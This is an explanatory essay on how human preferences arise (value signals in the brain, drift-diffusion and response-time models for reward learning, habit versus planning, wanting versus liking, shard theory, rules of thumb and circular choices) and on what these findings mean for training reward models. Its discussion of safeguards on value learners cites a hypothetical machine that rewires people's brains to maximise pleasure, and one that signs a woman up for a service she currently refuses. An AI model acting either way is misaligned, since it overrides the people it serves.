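Both kinds of signal appear in the human orbitofrontal cortex. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients as they bid for snacks in an auction. Activity at some sites followed the value of the current snack, while activity at others also depended on the value of snacks offered earlier.

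The best way to test whether these neurons influence choices, rather than merely correlate with them, is to interfere with them. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* describes work in which a low electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of offers and biased monkeys' choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the offers' values. Researchers can distinguish these effects using the exchange rate, the point at which the monkey wavers between offers. Raising the value of offer A shifts that point, while disrupting the comparison makes choices more erratic around the same point.

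Experiments that switch the region off have given less consistent results. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that mice chose between juices less well after researchers inactivated the lateral part. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that inactivating the medial part had no effect on rats' choices, and the same laboratory had earlier found no effect from inactivating the lateral part.

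The stimulation results make it hard to argue that the signals are a by-product of attention, at least in monkeys. They don't show that the brain uses a common currency, because stimulating a neuron that simply pushed the monkey towards grape juice would also bias its choices. The addition test provides evidence on that question that stimulation can't. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* accepts that the same regions track the value of money, smells and attractive faces, but still doubts that people weigh everything on one scale.

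### Scales and balances

A kitchen scale shows how heavy a bag of flour is. A pan balance only tips towards the heavier of two bags. Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, use the balance to explain how someone could choose without ever computing a value, and they divide theories of choice by how much measuring the brain has to do:

- Absolute value: the brain gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options, then picks the highest. Expected utility and prospect theory both work this way.
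- Relative value: the brain uses scales, but the value of an option or its features depends on what else is available. Regret theory is an example, since it lowers the value of an outcome if another option would have turned out better.
- Comparison only: the brain has no scale of value and registers only that one thing is more or less than another.

Much of their evidence against absolute values comes from asking people to price things. In one experiment, people chose from a list what a 50% chance of winning £200 was worth. When the list was £40, £50, £60 and £70, most people chose £60. When it was £90, £100, £110 and £120, the most popular choice was £100. Someone with a stable value of £80 should have picked £70 from the first list and £90 from the second. In another experiment, participants felt an electric shock and then bid money to avoid fifteen more. They offered more to avoid the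 same pain when recent shocks had been milder, and their bids depended heavily on how much cash they had for that trial.

These results count against the idea that people can simply look up how much they value something, but people may still have such a value and judge it inaccurately. Vlaev and colleagues mention a theory in which the brain has only noisy estimates of value and uses the context to improve them. For example, a person unsure what the gamble is worth might reasonably assume that the researchers had listed sensible prices.

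The theory of decision by sampling explains preferences through comparisons alone, without a scale of value. It assumes that people compare an amount with others they happen to remember and count how many it exceeds. Suppose a man remembers sums of £5, £10, £20, £50, £200 and £1,000. A rise from £15 to £65 passes two of them, while a rise from £215 to £265 passes none. He will care more about an extra £50 when he has little, as if he had a curved utility function, simply because he remembers more small sums than large ones.

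We therefore can't use orderly choices to decide between the theories. Vlaev and colleagues point out that people who keep comparing things with the same background will make stable choices even if they have no scale. The high consistency scores in the Dutch budget experiment are compatible with all three kinds of theory. A reward model can still score the replies such people compare, but its scores may stop predicting their choices once the chatbot's replies change, because the background for comparison changes too.

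### The drift-diffusion model

Most theories of comparison say that it takes time. The leading account of how this works is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Imagine an annotator comparing replies A and B with a running tally in her head:

1. The tally starts at zero.
2. At each moment she picks up a little evidence about which reply is better. Evidence for A raises the tally and evidence for B lowers it.
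3. The evidence is noisy, so the tally wanders, but on average it moves at a steady rate m, called the drift. The better she finds A compared with B, the larger m is.
4. When the tally reaches an upper bound, a, she chooses A. If it reaches −a first, she chooses B.

The bound measures her caution. A high bound makes her wait for more evidence, so that a run of misleading noise is less likely to decide the matter. If we measure the noise in units that make it equal to 1, the model gives

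P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

Suppose one annotator has a = 1 and m = 1, and another has a = 2 and m = 0.5. In both cases am = 1, so both choose A 88% of the time. But the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. The second annotator's preference is only half as strong, but she chooses A just as often because she is more cautious.

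The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with 2am in place of the gap between the scores. A reward model trained on either annotator's clicks would learn a gap of 2, which mixes how much better the annotator finds A with how careful she is. We can separate the two if we also have response times. The share of choices for A minus the share for B equals tanh(am), which is 0.76 for both annotators. Dividing this by the mean time gives m/a, which is 1 for the first annotator and 0.25 for the second. We know from the choices that am = 1 for both, so multiplying m/a by am gives m² values of 1 and 0.25, and the drifts are 1 and 0.5.

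People take longest to choose between options they like about equally, which is when the choice matters least. Hayden and Niv give the example of shoppers who spend more time deciding between brands of tuna than the possible saving is worth. They treat this as a sign that people are bad at converting time and money into a common currency. In the drift-diffusion model, the choice is slow because the tally has almost no drift and reaches a bound only when noise carries it there.

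The evidence in the model need not come from utilities. The drift could be the difference between two values supplied by neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, or it could come from a series of remembered comparisons, as in decision by sampling. So even a perfect fit to choices and response times would not settle Hayden and Niv's dispute with their opponents.

### Where people look

Krajbich and colleagues extended the model in 2010 to include gaze, so that the option a person is not looking at counts for less. Suppose two snacks are each worth 4 to her, and the one she isn't looking at counts for half. While she looks at the left snack, the drift is 4 − 2 = 2 towards it, and while she looks at the right snack, the drift is 2 towards that one. If she spends 60% of the time looking left, the average drift is 0.4 towards the left snack, although she values the two equally.

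Looking could also be a result of liking, since people look at what they are about to choose. But Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which directing people's attention to an option changed how often they chose it, which suggests that at least some of the influence runs from attention to choice. In an annotation task, people could therefore choose a reply because it came first or had a table that caught their attention. Developers can correct for position by randomizing the order of the replies. A table is harder to correct for because it is part of the reply, so a reward model will score the reply higher for the attention it received.

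### Learning from response times

Several groups have built the drift-diffusion model into preference learning. They all start from the idea, explained in *ResponseRank* (2025), that a fast choice suggests a strong preference. Response times are most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. With a = 1, a drift of 2 gives 98.2% of choices to the better option and a drift of 3 gives 99.8%. In either case, a developer who collected twenty clicks would probably see all twenty go to the same reply, but the mean response times, 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, differ by almost a third.

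*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies this to reward models and assumes that everyone has the same reward function. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) covers a wider range of models. It proves that the estimation error for the drift-diffusion model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In an experiment on choices between sooner and later payments, including response times led to accurate predictions and changed the estimates of economically important quantities. Many experiments already store time stamps, so researchers could often try the method on old data.

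Two papers from 2026 deal with annotators who disagree. Suppose all annotators have a = 1. Seventy per cent slightly prefer reply A, with a drift of 0.5 towards it, and the rest strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards it. A gets 52% of the clicks, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first, but the average drift is 0.25 towards B. Response times help to reveal this difference in strength, because those who prefer B take 0.48 seconds on average and the others take 0.92. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses such differences to estimate the average drift without knowing which annotator made which choice. It treats this average as the utilitarian standard, which counts everyone's strength of preference equally.

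*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that must infer the tastes of a new kind of person from a few comparisons, without further training. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every possible set of tastes, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof fixes the bounds at plus and minus one half for everyone and assumes that several annotators share each set of tastes.

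These results assume that people decide roughly as the model describes and that the recorded time covers only the decision. With chatbot replies, it also includes reading. Suppose our first annotator, with a = 1 and m = 1, reads for 2.29 seconds before she starts to decide. Her average time is now 3.05 seconds, the same as the second annotator's, so a learner that ignores reading time will estimate her preference at half its true strength. Real replies can take a minute to read, far longer than a decision of a second or two. Psychologists usually subtract an estimate of the time spent on anything but deciding. This works for a pair of snacks, but an annotator probably starts to judge a long reply while she is still reading it.

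Distraction has a similar effect. If a 30-second phone call interrupts one of the first annotator's twenty choices, her mean time rises to 2.26 seconds and her estimated drift falls from 1 to 0.58. A developer can discard very long times, but this may remove the choices the annotator thought about hardest. Without some correction, a method that weights people by speed also gives the most influence to those who hurry, such as annotators who click quickly because they are paid by the item. Comparing each annotator only with herself, on replies of similar length, would help with hurried annotators and slow readers.

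Difficulty is harder to correct for because it affects the drift itself. Setting the noise to 1 was a choice of units. If the drift, the bound and the noise all doubled, the choices and response times would stay the same, so only the ratio of drift to noise is measurable. An annotator who cares a lot about getting a medicine dose right, but doesn't know which dose is right, will therefore respond slowly and inconsistently, just like someone who hardly cares. The developer could give her a reference table and see whether she speeds up. Fast responses can also mislead. An annotator who always picks the longer reply can do so at a glance, and a learner that uses response times will assign her a strong preference for length.

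## Preferences as learned associations

A person can also choose quickly because she has made the same choice many times. An annotator who has read thousands of chatbot replies may pick the friendly one without comparing the replies, because friendly replies have usually served her well. On this account, a preference is the value a person has learned to attach to something through experience.

### How experience attaches value

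Learning theory separates reward from value. Reward is the immediate signal that something is good or bad, such as the taste of food or the pain of a burn. Value is a learned prediction of the reward to come. The simplest rule for learning it is

V becomes V + k(r − V),

where V is the current value, r is the reward that has just arrived, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the value changes.

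A man starts using a vending machine at work. One button gives him a chocolate bar, which is worth 1 to him, and k is 0.2. The value of pressing the button starts at 0, and each bar closes a fifth of the remaining gap between that value and 1. The first bar raises it to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and the tenth to 0.89.

Value also spreads backwards to whatever comes before a reward. The corridor to the machine never gives him chocolate, but it leads to a button with a value of 0.89, and the rule can use that number in place of r to update the corridor's value. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explains that fear can spread in the same way. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. Staying away also keeps them from learning that the zoo is harmless, because the rule changes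 a value only when an outcome arrives.

Now the man eats a chocolate bar at a friend's house and finds he no longer likes chocolate. If he uses the machine out of habit, the button keeps its value of 0.89, because he hasn't yet pressed it and been disappointed. Three disappointing bars would bring it down to 0.46, and ten to 0.10. If he plans instead, he works out that the button gives chocolate and that chocolate is now worth nothing to him, so the button's value drops to 0 before he presses it again. Researchers call the habit system model-free because it works without a model of what leads to what, and they call the planning system model-based.

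### Devaluation experiments

Adams and Dickinson devised a test for this difference in rats, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. They return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from new outcomes. If it presses less, it must be using what it knows about the lever and the food. Rats press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

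*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many animal experiments in which extensive training produced no habit, including a classic study of rats that learned two actions for two different foods. Bar Or and Klavir (2021) also used two levers and two rewards in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, but their mice stopped adjusting their behavior after long practice.

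Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, ran the test on people. Thirty-two participants pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips. Half trained for 16 minutes on one day, and half for 96 minutes spread over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a three-minute test without rewards, the group with less training pressed less for that snack, while the group with more training kept pressing for it.

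This looked like a human habit forming, but others have struggled to repeat the result. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through longer training, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses two further failures. In both, most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained, and the researchers concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit.

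Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, longer training did not make responses less sensitive to the change. About two thirds of the students clearly responded less for the devalued outcome, and that share was higher after three days of training than after one, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Students whose liking for the outcome had fallen less also tended to cut back less (a correlation of 0.32). Some apparent habits in these experiments are therefore probably deliberate attempts to get something the person still wants.

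The evidence for human habits is stronger when people have little time to respond. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge, people fall back on practised responses when they must respond very fast, but follow their current goals when they have longer to prepare. Years of daily repetition may also form habits that three days in a laboratory can't. Both points apply to annotators who judge thousands of replies at speed. A developer could try a devaluation test on them by announcing that the friendly replies in the next batch contain more errors. If an annotator is planning, her preference for friendliness should fall at once. If it returns when she has to answer quickly, habit is a likely reason.

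### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, looked for signs of both habit and planning in the same choices. Their 17 participants each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, a participant first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a red screen 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise, and B did the reverse. On the screen that appeared, the participant made a second choice, which could win money. The chances of winning changed slowly throughout the experiment.

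The most informative trials are those in which A unexpectedly leads to the blue screen and the participant wins there. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and k is 0.2, so that a win raises a value to 0.6. Habit raises the value of the first choice, so A is worth 0.6 and B is still worth 0.5. Planning raises the value of the blue screen, which B reaches more often. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so a planner should switch to B after winning with A.

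Participants showed signs of both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. In a model that mixed the two, the median weights were 61% on habit and 39% on planning. With those weights, our participant would still favour A by 0.045 after the unusual win, compared with 0.077 after an ordinary win. Daw and colleagues doubt that the two systems are fully separate, because reward signals in one brain region showed a similar mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) also found both strategies in people with alcohol use disorder.

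In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) report that a planner who misunderstands the task can produce the same mixture. They found that many participants misunderstood it. When given more detailed instructions, people mostly planned and showed little or no sign of simple habit.

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) instead gave people a simplified version of the task without at first telling them how it worked. Participants began by repeating whatever choice had just been rewarded. By the third 300-trial session, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear signs of planning. Planning increased sharply when the researchers explained the task's structure. Models of planners with mistaken beliefs fitted the earlier sessions worse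 than the standard models did.

These results are compatible if people plan when they know what their choices lead to, and otherwise repeat what has worked. People may also avoid the effort of planning when it doesn't help, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) showed in simulations that planning doesn't improve performance in the original task. The 61% figure therefore describes one task under one set of instructions, and a developer can't assume that annotators rely on habit to the same degree. Telling annotators what users will do with a reply might change both what they know and how they judge it.

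People may also have systems between habit and planning. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) report two experiments consistent with people storing predictions of which situations tend to follow which. Someone who chose this way would stop pressing the button that delivers chocolate as soon as he went off chocolate, but would be slower to adjust if the same button began to deliver crisps.

### Wanting and liking

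The update rule uses one number for how good something is, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argued that the brain has at least two separate processes. Liking is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the pull towards it, as in appetite or craving. A smoker may crave a cigarette that she barely enjoys. Sotala reports that some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the opposite.

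A salt experiment that Tindell and colleagues published in 2009 shows how quickly wanting and liking can change. Rats usually neither want nor like an intensely salty taste. When their bodies are short of salt, they come to want and like it, and Sotala notes that they want it before they have tasted it in that state. The update rule can't explain this alone. If ten unpleasant tastes with r = −1 had given salt a value of −0.89, the value would stay there until the rat tried salt again and found it pleasant. The brain must be able to recalculate the value from the state of the body.

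A system that learns from behaviour therefore needs data on the person's state at the time. A shopping assistant that learns only from orders placed before lunch may infer that its user loves pastries. Her orders after lunch would not contradict that inference, because hunger changes how much she values a pastry.

### Sotala's definition of human values

Sotala uses these ideas to define what a machine should learn when it learns someone's values. His argument has five steps.

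1. Evolution favours animals that reproduce successfully, but an animal can't observe its own lifetime success. Evolution can only favour animals that find the right things rewarding, such as food or, in the young, play.
2. An animal that learns from reward needs a value function, a prediction of how much reward each situation will lead to.
3. It meets new situations all the time, so it must group those that lead to similar rewards. Concepts do this grouping.
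4. A person's values are concepts that cover situations in which she has received rewards. She comes to value some of them for their own sake, and goes on valuing them even if the original reward stops.
5. Affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with a concept, encodes at least part of the value function. The feeling changes with context, as when a familiar street seems threatening at night.

The first two steps are ordinary learning theory. For the third, Sotala cites a DeepMind system trained to play Atari games, which came to represent screens with similar values in similar ways even when they looked different. This shows that a learner can organise its concepts around reward. But the network was trained only to score points, so it had little else to organise them around, whereas people also need concepts for describing and explaining things.

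For the fifth step he relies partly on research into the affect heuristic, our tendency to judge an option by our immediate feeling about it. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted whether they engaged in those behaviours. In a representative survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it, separately from people's general worldview. These are correlations, and people may also come to feel good about what they already do or support. The salt experiment and the spreading fear of zoos are better evidence, because they show feelings changing in the ways a value function should.

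Sotala acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He also mentions evidence that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, which the theory would not have predicted. If some people reach moral judgements mainly by calculation, a model of their feelings will leave out part of their values.

### Liking as the target

When liking and wanting diverge, Sotala treats liking as the better guide to a person's preferences. He suggests that things we want without liking are closer to unwelcome compulsions, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This view correctly classes a smoker's craving for cigarettes she doesn't enjoy as closer to a compulsion than a preference.

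Sotala's theory does less well for a woman who sits with her dying father every night. She wants to be there but gets no pleasure from it, so a learner that counted only liking might arrange for her to stay at home. Sotala could answer that his theory concerns feelings about concepts, and that she feels strongly about being a good daughter. But that changes the meaning of "liking". Berridge uses the word for the pleasure of having something, such as the taste of sugar. Her feeling about being a good daughter can move her to go to the hospital however painful the visit is, and in that role it resembles wanting.

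Maximising pleasure is also dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that a powerful enough machine could do this most easily by altering our brains so that we felt intense pleasure while lying still on the ground. They argue that satisfying desires would be no safer as a goal, since a machine could rewire us to desire nothing but lying there.

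Sotala's proposed learner has some protection against this. It would judge its own actions by a person's existing values, so it would not rewrite her brain if those values rejected that. Much of her safety comes from this check, which would be just as useful in a system that learned what she wants instead of what she likes. The choice of liking over wanting then matters mostly in ordinary cases, such as whether a video service should learn from people's clicks or from the ratings they give after watching. A service that collects both can at least check where they differ before anyone decides which should count.

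### Shard theory

Shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner presented in 2022, ties values more closely to particular situations. A shard is a part of someone's decision-making that past reward has strengthened, and it becomes active in situations like those where it was useful. A child whose parents praised her for sharing toys with her sister may share readily at home but feel no urge to share with strangers.

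Pope had outlined similar ideas earlier that year in an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*. He described values as a collection of context-dependent strategies for getting reward. Two people with identical reward circuits would develop different values if different strategies had worked for them. He also claimed, more boldly, that our values should tend to be self-preserving, because the brain prunes circuits it doesn't use, and a circuit that leads a person into situations where she will use it should survive longer.

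Pope applies this to someone who learned as a child not to steal and is now considering becoming a utilitarian. She might reject utilitarianism because it could permit robbing a bank for a good cause. She might accept it only for questions her earlier values don't cover, such as which charity to support. Or she might adopt a version that includes a rule against theft. Many people reason differently about charity and theft, which we would have no reason to expect if they had a single utility function.

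Pope uses the same idea to explain why most of us would refuse wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. It would produce more reward than our values ever have, but it would also leave those values unused. Another participant in the discussion gave a simpler explanation: wireheading would leave people vulnerable and so reduce their pleasure later. Pope replied that wireheading still seems wrong even if a machine guarantees a lifetime of pleasure. His critic answered that it would also frustrate curiosity, which the brain rewards too. Pope also claims that self-protecting circuits make us want to preserve the variety of the present world. Another objection was that people might instead have learned early on that a variety of tools and foods is useful, or that boredom might drive them towards new things.

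One participant also asked how much planning these circuits are supposed to do. Pope admitted that his account was a simplification and that the brain puts together a new configuration of circuits for each input. This makes the theory hard to test, because if shards have no fixed boundaries, we can describe almost any inconsistency as a compromise between them. The claim that values depend on context and past reward is much better supported than the claim that they protect themselves, since each of Pope's examples of self-protection has another plausible explanation.

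The better-supported claim still matters for preference learning. If a woman judges blunt feedback to be better at work and worse at home, a standard reward model trained without that context will average the two judgements and treat the difference as noise. To learn the difference, the developer would need to collect judgements in several settings and record the setting of each.

### Choices reveal value, and reward only indirectly

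Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer a reward function, but people choose according to value, which includes their predictions about what will happen next. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that the method therefore recovers people's preferences rather than the rewards that helped to produce them.

He gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't enjoy being vaccinated but wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome o as

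V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over other outcomes x,

where r(o) is how good o is in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if it doesn't. Let the flu be worth −100 to Miriam and staying well be worth 0. She thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Its impact is then −5 − (−20) = 15. Since vaccination has no value for her in itself, its total value is also 15. If she learned that she was already immune, its value would fall to 0. A learner that had recorded 15 as a reward would go on recommending the vaccine.

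Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake. It usually adds up rewards over many steps, so a learner whose model covered the following winter could attach the reward to staying well. The mistake arises when the model ends at the clinic visit. A reward model trained on annotators' clicks has a similar limit, because it scores a reply without representing what happens to the user afterwards. Its score may reflect all the effects the annotator expected the reply to have, even where those expectations were wrong.

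The update rule may explain why such mistakes can last. If an annotator likes friendly replies because they have usually been accurate, her feeling won't change until she discovers that some of them are false. She may never find out, because it is the user who acts on the reply. Developers could later tell annotators which replies were wrong. Comparing their judgements before and after would show how much of the preference had depended on expected accuracy.

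Some choices don't reveal what the chooser values. Sotala describes the Less Is More task, in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, although they understand the rule. A learner that assumed the children were pointing to get the best result would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. To avoid this mistake, it would have to account for how hard it is at that age to resist pointing at what you want. In an earlier essay, *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), Sotala objects more generally to equating someone's values with one unchanging reward function, because that seems to leave no room for inner conflict or for values that change.

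### Inferring values from other values

A learner also has to predict attitudes that no behaviour has revealed. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to show it. He calls the problem of predicting such attitudes the value generalisation problem. Statistics can solve it in some areas, as when Spotify predicts that someone will like a band she has never heard. They are less useful for highly personal situations, and they can't help with an event that has no precedent.

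De Font-Reaulx starts from how easily we predict other people's preferences. We are confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom because we assume that he cares about his health and expects scorpions to threaten it. De Font-Reaulx concludes that values have a rational generative structure, meaning that people value many things because they expect those things to promote a smaller number of more basic values. A learner can then infer basic values from people's choices and use those values to predict other preferences. From Miriam's vaccination, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and therefore that she would probably like a colleague with a fever to stay at home.

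He says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this structure, which is too strong given the dispute over whether value signals in the brain are values. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that people connect means with ends. The devaluation experiments support that claim well, since most of the students responded less when an outcome began to cost them money.

His method will work less well where people act from habit. If Miriam gets vaccinated every October only because her employer sends a nurse round, the inference that she fears the flu may be wrong. A learner could check whether she would still get the vaccine if it stopped working. It also has to know her beliefs, since she might think her vaccination protects an elderly grandmother. The structure explains how some values depend on others but doesn't supply the most basic ones. That matters little for predicting her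 attitude to a catastrophe, which would damage almost anything she could care about, but more for predicting whether she would want to live to 150.

Sotala gives a historical case in which the reasons behind a value mattered. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land, and aeroplanes raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A learner that knew only that landowners wanted control of the air would have to side with them, but one that knew why they wanted it could see that a high-altitude plane takes almost nothing from them. It could also see why the farmer in the 1946 case was an exception. He had lost chickens that panicked when military planes flew low over his barn, and the court agreed that he had a claim.

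### Predicting the response to something new

The accounts in this section imply different ways for a learner to predict someone's attitude to something new. For example, a company might offer a woman a chatbot that imitates her late father, when she has never encountered anything like it.

| Account | Her first reaction depends on | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule alone | What she has learned from similar products | Using the chatbot |
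| Sotala | Her feelings about the concepts it brings to mind, such as "Dad" or "fake" | A different description, or a different mood |
| Shard theory | Which learned responses the situation triggers | Meeting it at home instead of in an advertisement |
| De Font-Reaulx | What she expects it to do to other things she values | New information about its effects |

We can test these predictions separately. If renaming the service changes her mind while she knows the same facts, her feelings about concepts matter. If she loses interest on learning that the company sells recordings of the conversations, she is reasoning about consequences. Most people would probably react to both, and the balance may depend on the subject. Someone hearing a new kind of music has few consequences to reason about, so her reaction to similar music better predicts whether she will like it. Her preference about a new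 medical treatment should depend more on the consequences she expects.

Sotala also suggests that a learner unsure about a scenario could predict how much reward the person would get from living in it, and how much she would come to value it as a result. The woman might refuse the chatbot today but be unwilling to give it up after a month of nightly conversations. That prediction would give the learner a reason to sign her up. Under Sotala's other safeguard, which judges the learner's actions by her current values, the learner should not sign her up.

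## Preferences as rules of thumb

People can also use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to judge something unfamiliar without predicting where it will lead or consulting their feelings about it. Psychologists have written several of these rules as exact procedures, so we can work out which choices each rule would produce and compare them with the choices people actually make.

### Four procedures

In 1972, Amos Tversky, who later helped develop prospect theory, proposed a model of choice called elimination by aspects. The chooser treats each option as a set of features, or aspects. She picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains.

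Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, use an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A buyer is choosing between a recording of a Debussy suite and a recording of a Beethoven symphony. If "Beethoven" has a weight of 11 and "Debussy" a weight of 10, she buys the Beethoven 11 times out of 21, or 52% of the time. Now the shop adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. She still decides mainly between composers, so Debussy keeps its 48% and the Beethoven recordings get about 26% each. The original Beethoven recording used to outsell the Debussy and now sells far less. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options can't reproduce this. It treats the second Beethoven recording as if it were by a third composer, and gives each Beethoven recording 34% and the Debussy 31%.

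Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had earlier described the lexicographic semiorder, a rule in which the chooser compares options on the most important feature and takes the better one if the gap is big enough. If the gap is small, she decides on the next feature. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates score within three IQ points of each other, he treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

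The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) proposed in *The Priority Heuristic*, applies the same idea to gambles. For gambles with two possible gains, it has three steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, take the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely.
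3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the bigger best outcome.

These steps explain the Allais choices without any curves for value or probability. Between a certain $1 million and a gamble that could pay $5 million or nothing, the worst outcomes differ by $1 million. That exceeds a tenth of $5 million, so the chooser takes the certain million. In the other pair, the worst outcome of both gambles is nothing, and its probabilities, 89% and 90%, differ by only one percentage point. The first two steps therefore don't settle the choice, and she takes the gamble that could pay $5 million.

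The theory of decision by sampling also describes a rule of thumb, in which people count how many remembered amounts an option exceeds. An annotator who uses it may call a 200-word reply long one week and, after reading many longer replies, call it short the next.

### Predicting majorities and predicting people

Brandstätter and colleagues tested how often the priority heuristic predicts the gamble most people chose. It was right on all 14 problems they took from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, while the 1992 version of prospect theory was right on 64% on average. The heuristic also did better on 90 pairs of five-outcome lotteries (87% against 73%) and on 56 choices inferred from the prices people put on gambles (89% against 79%). To avoid rewarding prospect theory for fitting noise, they used parameters estimated from other sets of problems. With parameters fitted to the same problems,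 prospect theory reached 87% on the lotteries and 91% on the choices inferred from prices.

Matching the majority is weak evidence that anyone used the heuristic. If three people face three problems and each departs from the heuristic on a different one, two of the three still choose as it predicts in every problem. The heuristic then matches every majority, although nobody followed it throughout. Birnbaum (2010) looked at individuals instead and found that few fitted any lexicographic semiorder. He describes the priority heuristic as a variant with extra features chosen to reproduce certain earlier data. The most common individual patterns were those that his own rival model predicted, so others should repeat the test.

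### Preferences that go in a circle

Thresholds can make someone's choices circular. Suppose an annotator is judging three replies, P, Q and R, to a medical question.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 3 |
| Q | 74 | 6 |
| R | 68 | 9 |

Suppose a person compares replies two at a time. She takes the more accurate reply if the accuracy gap exceeds 10 points, and otherwise the warmer one. Reply P is the most accurate and R the warmest, with Q in between on both. P and Q are 6 points apart in accuracy, so she takes Q. Q and R are also 6 points apart, so she takes R. But P and R are 12 points apart, so she takes P. Her preferences form a cycle, so giving each reply a single score can't reproduce all three choices.

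The circle can arise even when she uses all the information. Suppose she squares each accuracy gap and multiplies each warmth gap by 15, so that large errors worry her disproportionately. Between P and Q, P gets 36 for accuracy and Q gets 45 for warmth, so Q wins. R beats Q in the same way. But between P and R, P gets 144 for accuracy and R gets only 90 for warmth, so P wins. Tversky proved a general version of this result for people who compare options one feature at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more features, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage grows in strict proportion to the gap.

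Tversky also expected people to compare feature by feature more often when they see the features one at a time, as in a debate that takes each issue in turn. An annotation form that asks which reply is more accurate, then which is warmer, then which is better overall may therefore encourage circular choices. Asking annotators to rate each reply separately should make circular choices rarer.

### Tversky's gamblers

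Tversky used five gambles to test whether people make circular choices. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some people to take the bigger prize when two chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart.

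In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed this pattern, and Tversky invited them back. Over five weeks, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. With the gambles labeled a to e from the biggest prize to the smallest, one student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he chose a over e only 15% of the time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time, and by that standard six of the eight had circular preferences. The circularity was statistically significant for five of them.

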